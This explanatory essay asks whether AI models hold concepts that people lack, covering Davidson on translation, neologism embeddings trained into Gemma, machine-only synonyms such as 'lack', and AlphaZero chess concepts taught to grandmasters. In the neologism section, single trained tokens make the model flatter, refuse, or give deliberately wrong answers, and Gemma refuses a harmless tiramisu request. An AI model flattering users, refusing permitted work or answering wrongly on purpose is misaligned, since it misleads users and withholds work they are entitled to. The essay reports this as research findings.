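(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the sentence buttons, but they seem to have used natural logarithms there. Base 2 gives 52,400.)

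All four programs can produce any text, so they have the same expressive power, but they differ greatly in how much of this book they already contain. Learning increases how much of a subject a mind already contains. That amount can even be negative, since someone used to thinking of time as the same for everyone may need more information to grasp relativity than it takes to specify the theory.

The reply has two weak points. First, $T(c)$ depends on the language used to measure it. The invariance theorem limits the difference between languages, but that limit can be larger than $T(c)$ for an everyday concept, so the measure is better for comparing one learner before and after a lesson than for comparing concepts. Second, the reply assumes that a concept is only a computation. Fodor held that "dog" means dogs because the concept is causally linked to actual dogs, so he could deny that a universal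 computer without that link has the concept, even though it could run any program.

The distinction between building a concept and already possessing it is useful for language models even if one rejects the rest of the argument. A fixed network that makes one pass over its input can combine features only to a limited extent. If it can write out its reasoning, it can name an intermediate result and use it again. The written text then plays a role similar to that of the paper that lets a person, in principle, carry out any computation.

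### Recognising a concept we can't express

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that if we could translate none of another mind's apparent language into ours, we would have no reason to think it had a language or a scheme of concepts.

To treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to suppose that it has beliefs and means to communicate them. We find out what it believes and means by interpreting what it says, which involves translating at least some of it. If every attempt at translation fails, we have no evidence that the noises are speech. Davidson held that we don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translation, so we can't fall back on supposing that the creature's sentences are mostly true but untranslatable. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true by saying that it is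 true if and only if snow is white, which translates it. Davidson also pointed out that Whorf used English to explain how alien the Hopi language was supposed to be.

Partial failures are possible on this view, but they are hard to classify. An interpreter has to begin by assuming that speakers are right about most things, since otherwise the interpreter couldn't match their words to the world. Any remaining mismatch could be a difference in belief or in concepts. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position or may use the word differently, and you can't tell which from one remark. The same uncertainty would arise if a model's use of "harmful" differed slightly from ours.

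Thomas Nagel objected that people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that there were no concepts beyond theirs, since adults have many. Nagel seems right that concepts beyond ours can exist, but his objection doesn't undermine the weaker conclusion that we need some shared ground before we can identify a concept we lack. The shared ground doesn't have to be verbal. With a chess program, people share the rules and the aim of winning, and they can inspect the program's internal vectors.

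### Training a new word

In the paper that imagined English without the word "house", Hewitt and colleagues also tried adding words to a language model. They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and gave it an embedding, which is the vector that the model looks up for a token. They then wrote prompts containing the new token and paired each with one answer that showed the concept and one that didn't. Gradient descent adjusted the embedding to find

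$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $E_w$ is the embedding of the new word, $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ is the answer that shows the concept, and $y_r$ is the one that doesn't. The loss $L$ is low when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. All other parameters stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

One of the new words was for obeying a length limit. The researchers took prompts that ended with an instruction such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words" and replaced "ensure" with the new word. On questions it hadn't seen in training, the ordinary model never met the length limits, but with the new word it met them much more often.

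Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, wrote a series of answers to each question, each meant to differ from the ones before, and the word's embedding was trained to favour the latest answer over the previous one. In the test, Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within 40 guesses more than 99 percent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 percent chance. The new word made its guesses much more varied, although this is a very simple test of variety.

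A third word was meant to convey a concept from the model to people, instead of the reverse. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the word's embedding was trained to favour the highest-scoring ones. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma gave the results an average of 3.8. The average was 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" the new word, and Gemma refused one such request, for a tiramisu recipe. Training had never included "not", so the word worked in a phrase that was new to the model. The gap in scores is small, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4.

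### Asking the model what its new word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters. They trained each word on 2,100 examples, all using the request "Give me a ___ answer". They then asked the model to describe each word in English, which they call self-verbalization.

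A fluent description could be made up, so they tested each description by putting it in a prompt in place of the new word. Some were single-word synonyms and others were longer. For the longer ones, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into an instruction. The table compares the results on 100 new questions. In the last three rows, another model scored how strongly the answers showed the concept, from 1 to 10.

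| Concept | Usual answers | Training examples | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 1,061 | 953 |
| Short answer (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 23 | 381 |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Overuse of "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
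| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 2.8 |

On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The longer descriptions closed 83 percent and the best synonyms 39 percent.

The model had never seen a description of any of these words, so it is surprising that the descriptions worked at all. But a description can work without matching the concept. The training examples for "wrong answer" were factually mistaken, while the longer description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Replies that followed this instruction scored higher than the examples. A judge counts both kinds of answer as wrong, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

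Gemini may also have learned about a word from the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content. The twelve questions contained the new word, so Gemma's answers about flattery were themselves flattering. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like".

The synonyms also seem to reflect where training began more than what training added. The researchers started the embeddings for the length concepts from the existing word "accurate", and the model's synonyms for the "short answer" word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". They started the "like" embedding from "single", and the model gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

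The best-known result came from an informal early experiment. The researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word it had learned from examples of single-sentence answers. Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "lack". When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One answer, a tiramisu recipe, shrank to a list of three ingredients and the word "Repeat". The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been taught the new word. The researchers call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect.

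*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, reports that "lack" described the new word better than "single-sentence" did, judging by tone. When the researchers asked Gemma for a single-sentence answer, the result was less terse than with "lack" or the new word. "Lack" was far from the best synonym by sentence count, since "statement" brought the average down to 7 sentences. The example still shows that a model can connect an English word with a style of answer that the obvious English phrase doesn't capture. The connection also carried over to Gemini, which suggests that it isn't specific to one network, though Google made both models and they may share training data.

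### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, yet it shares many concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although the network had never been trained on human games.

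In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had explored, and searched for a direction in the network along which the preferred one scored higher at every step. They favoured directions that used few of the network's units. Such a direction may represent the idea behind the preferred continuation.

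They then applied two filters to the candidates. One tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. That version had to choose the same move as the final one in less than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept, a requirement that removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

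To check that a concept was new, they measured how well a limited number of directions from human games, $u_i^H$, could reproduce its vector $v$, compared with the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^A$:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{H}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{A}\Big\|^2$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This filter removed 27 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Neither filter requires anyone to put the concept into words, which helps with Davidson's problem because better play can reveal a concept before anyone can translate it.

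Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
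| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of gains and losses it should be at least 0.3, so the evidence that the improvement wasn't luck is weaker than they suggest.

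The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves, though the researchers think such experienced players would be less prone to this. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle whether the concepts caused the improvement, as it did for the network students. On the other hand, the grandmasters might have gained more with longer study. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap (2023)*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that they had only a fixed amount of time to absorb the concepts.

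It is also unclear exactly what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The pawn's new position weakens the black king enough for White to give up the queen later. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

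### Whether existing words or larger models would be enough

One objection to inventing words is that English can already describe any concept with enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. In the follow-up, the longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, which gives the objection some support. But some were over 100 words, and a user would have to repeat them in every new prompt.

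Gemma's long descriptions don't show that the concepts need long ones. A stronger model had produced the training examples from short English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible". Gemma described that same concept in more than 100 words. For the word "like", the original instruction was to use it as much as possible. The longer description mentioned "like" only as one of several informal fillers, and it recovered only a third of the effect. A model can therefore respond to a concept that has a short English name without being able to find that name.

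Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also respond to the objection that differences between human and machine concepts will disappear as models improve. They argue that the gap may have narrowed while models were approaching human ability, but will widen as models surpass it. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 in a game that included a move no expert had expected. People still discuss the idea behind that move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect models to keep reacting to meaningless changes in wording that people can't reason about.

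The evidence suggests that scale helps models learn people's concepts more than it helps people learn models' concepts. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt and asked models to work out what a made-up word meant, without training an embedding. Across five concepts, Gemma closed 46 percent of the gap this way, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 percent. By contrast, AlphaZero's strength made its play harder for people to understand.

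### A new concept or a new name

Training an embedding leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the model could already have done whatever it does with the new word, given the right vector. Its expressive power therefore stays the same, as we would expect from Fodor's argument. In the usual prompt, the new word also comes after the question. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the word can't change the vectors the model has computed for the question, only what the model does with them.

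An embedding can hold far more information than is needed to pick out an ordinary word. Each embedding in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, which at 16 bits each is up to 40,960 bits, while picking one of the model's roughly 262,000 existing tokens takes only 18. Most of those bits probably make no difference to the output, but there is still room for a meaning that would take many words to spell out. Once training has found the embedding, a user can express that meaning with a single token. This lowers $R(c)$, so in Rule and Piantadosi's terms the model possesses the concept more fully than before.

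An added concept should also work in more than one task. New words trained on a single form of request did less well in other wordings, where they closed 75 percent of the gap across five concepts, and 52 percent when a prompt combined two concepts. Training with more varied requests raised these figures to 96 and 76 percent. The new words are only in the model's input vocabulary, so the model can respond to them but can't use them when it writes to a person.

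All seven concepts already had simple English names, so none of them was missing. The closest to a real test was a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma's answers met this condition 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. However, the new word's embedding was trained on hundreds of examples, and using another new word to ask for a "short" answer met the condition 72 percent of the time. Much of what the first word captured may therefore have been brevity. It seems to have captured something else too, because adding it to a request for answers with many numbers raised the share that met the condition from 10 to 24 percent, and hardly any of those answers were short.

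The grandmasters, by contrast, seem to have learned to apply ideas that have no name, using moves and principles they could already describe. The best way for one of them to teach such an idea to another player might still be to show that player the same kind of puzzles.
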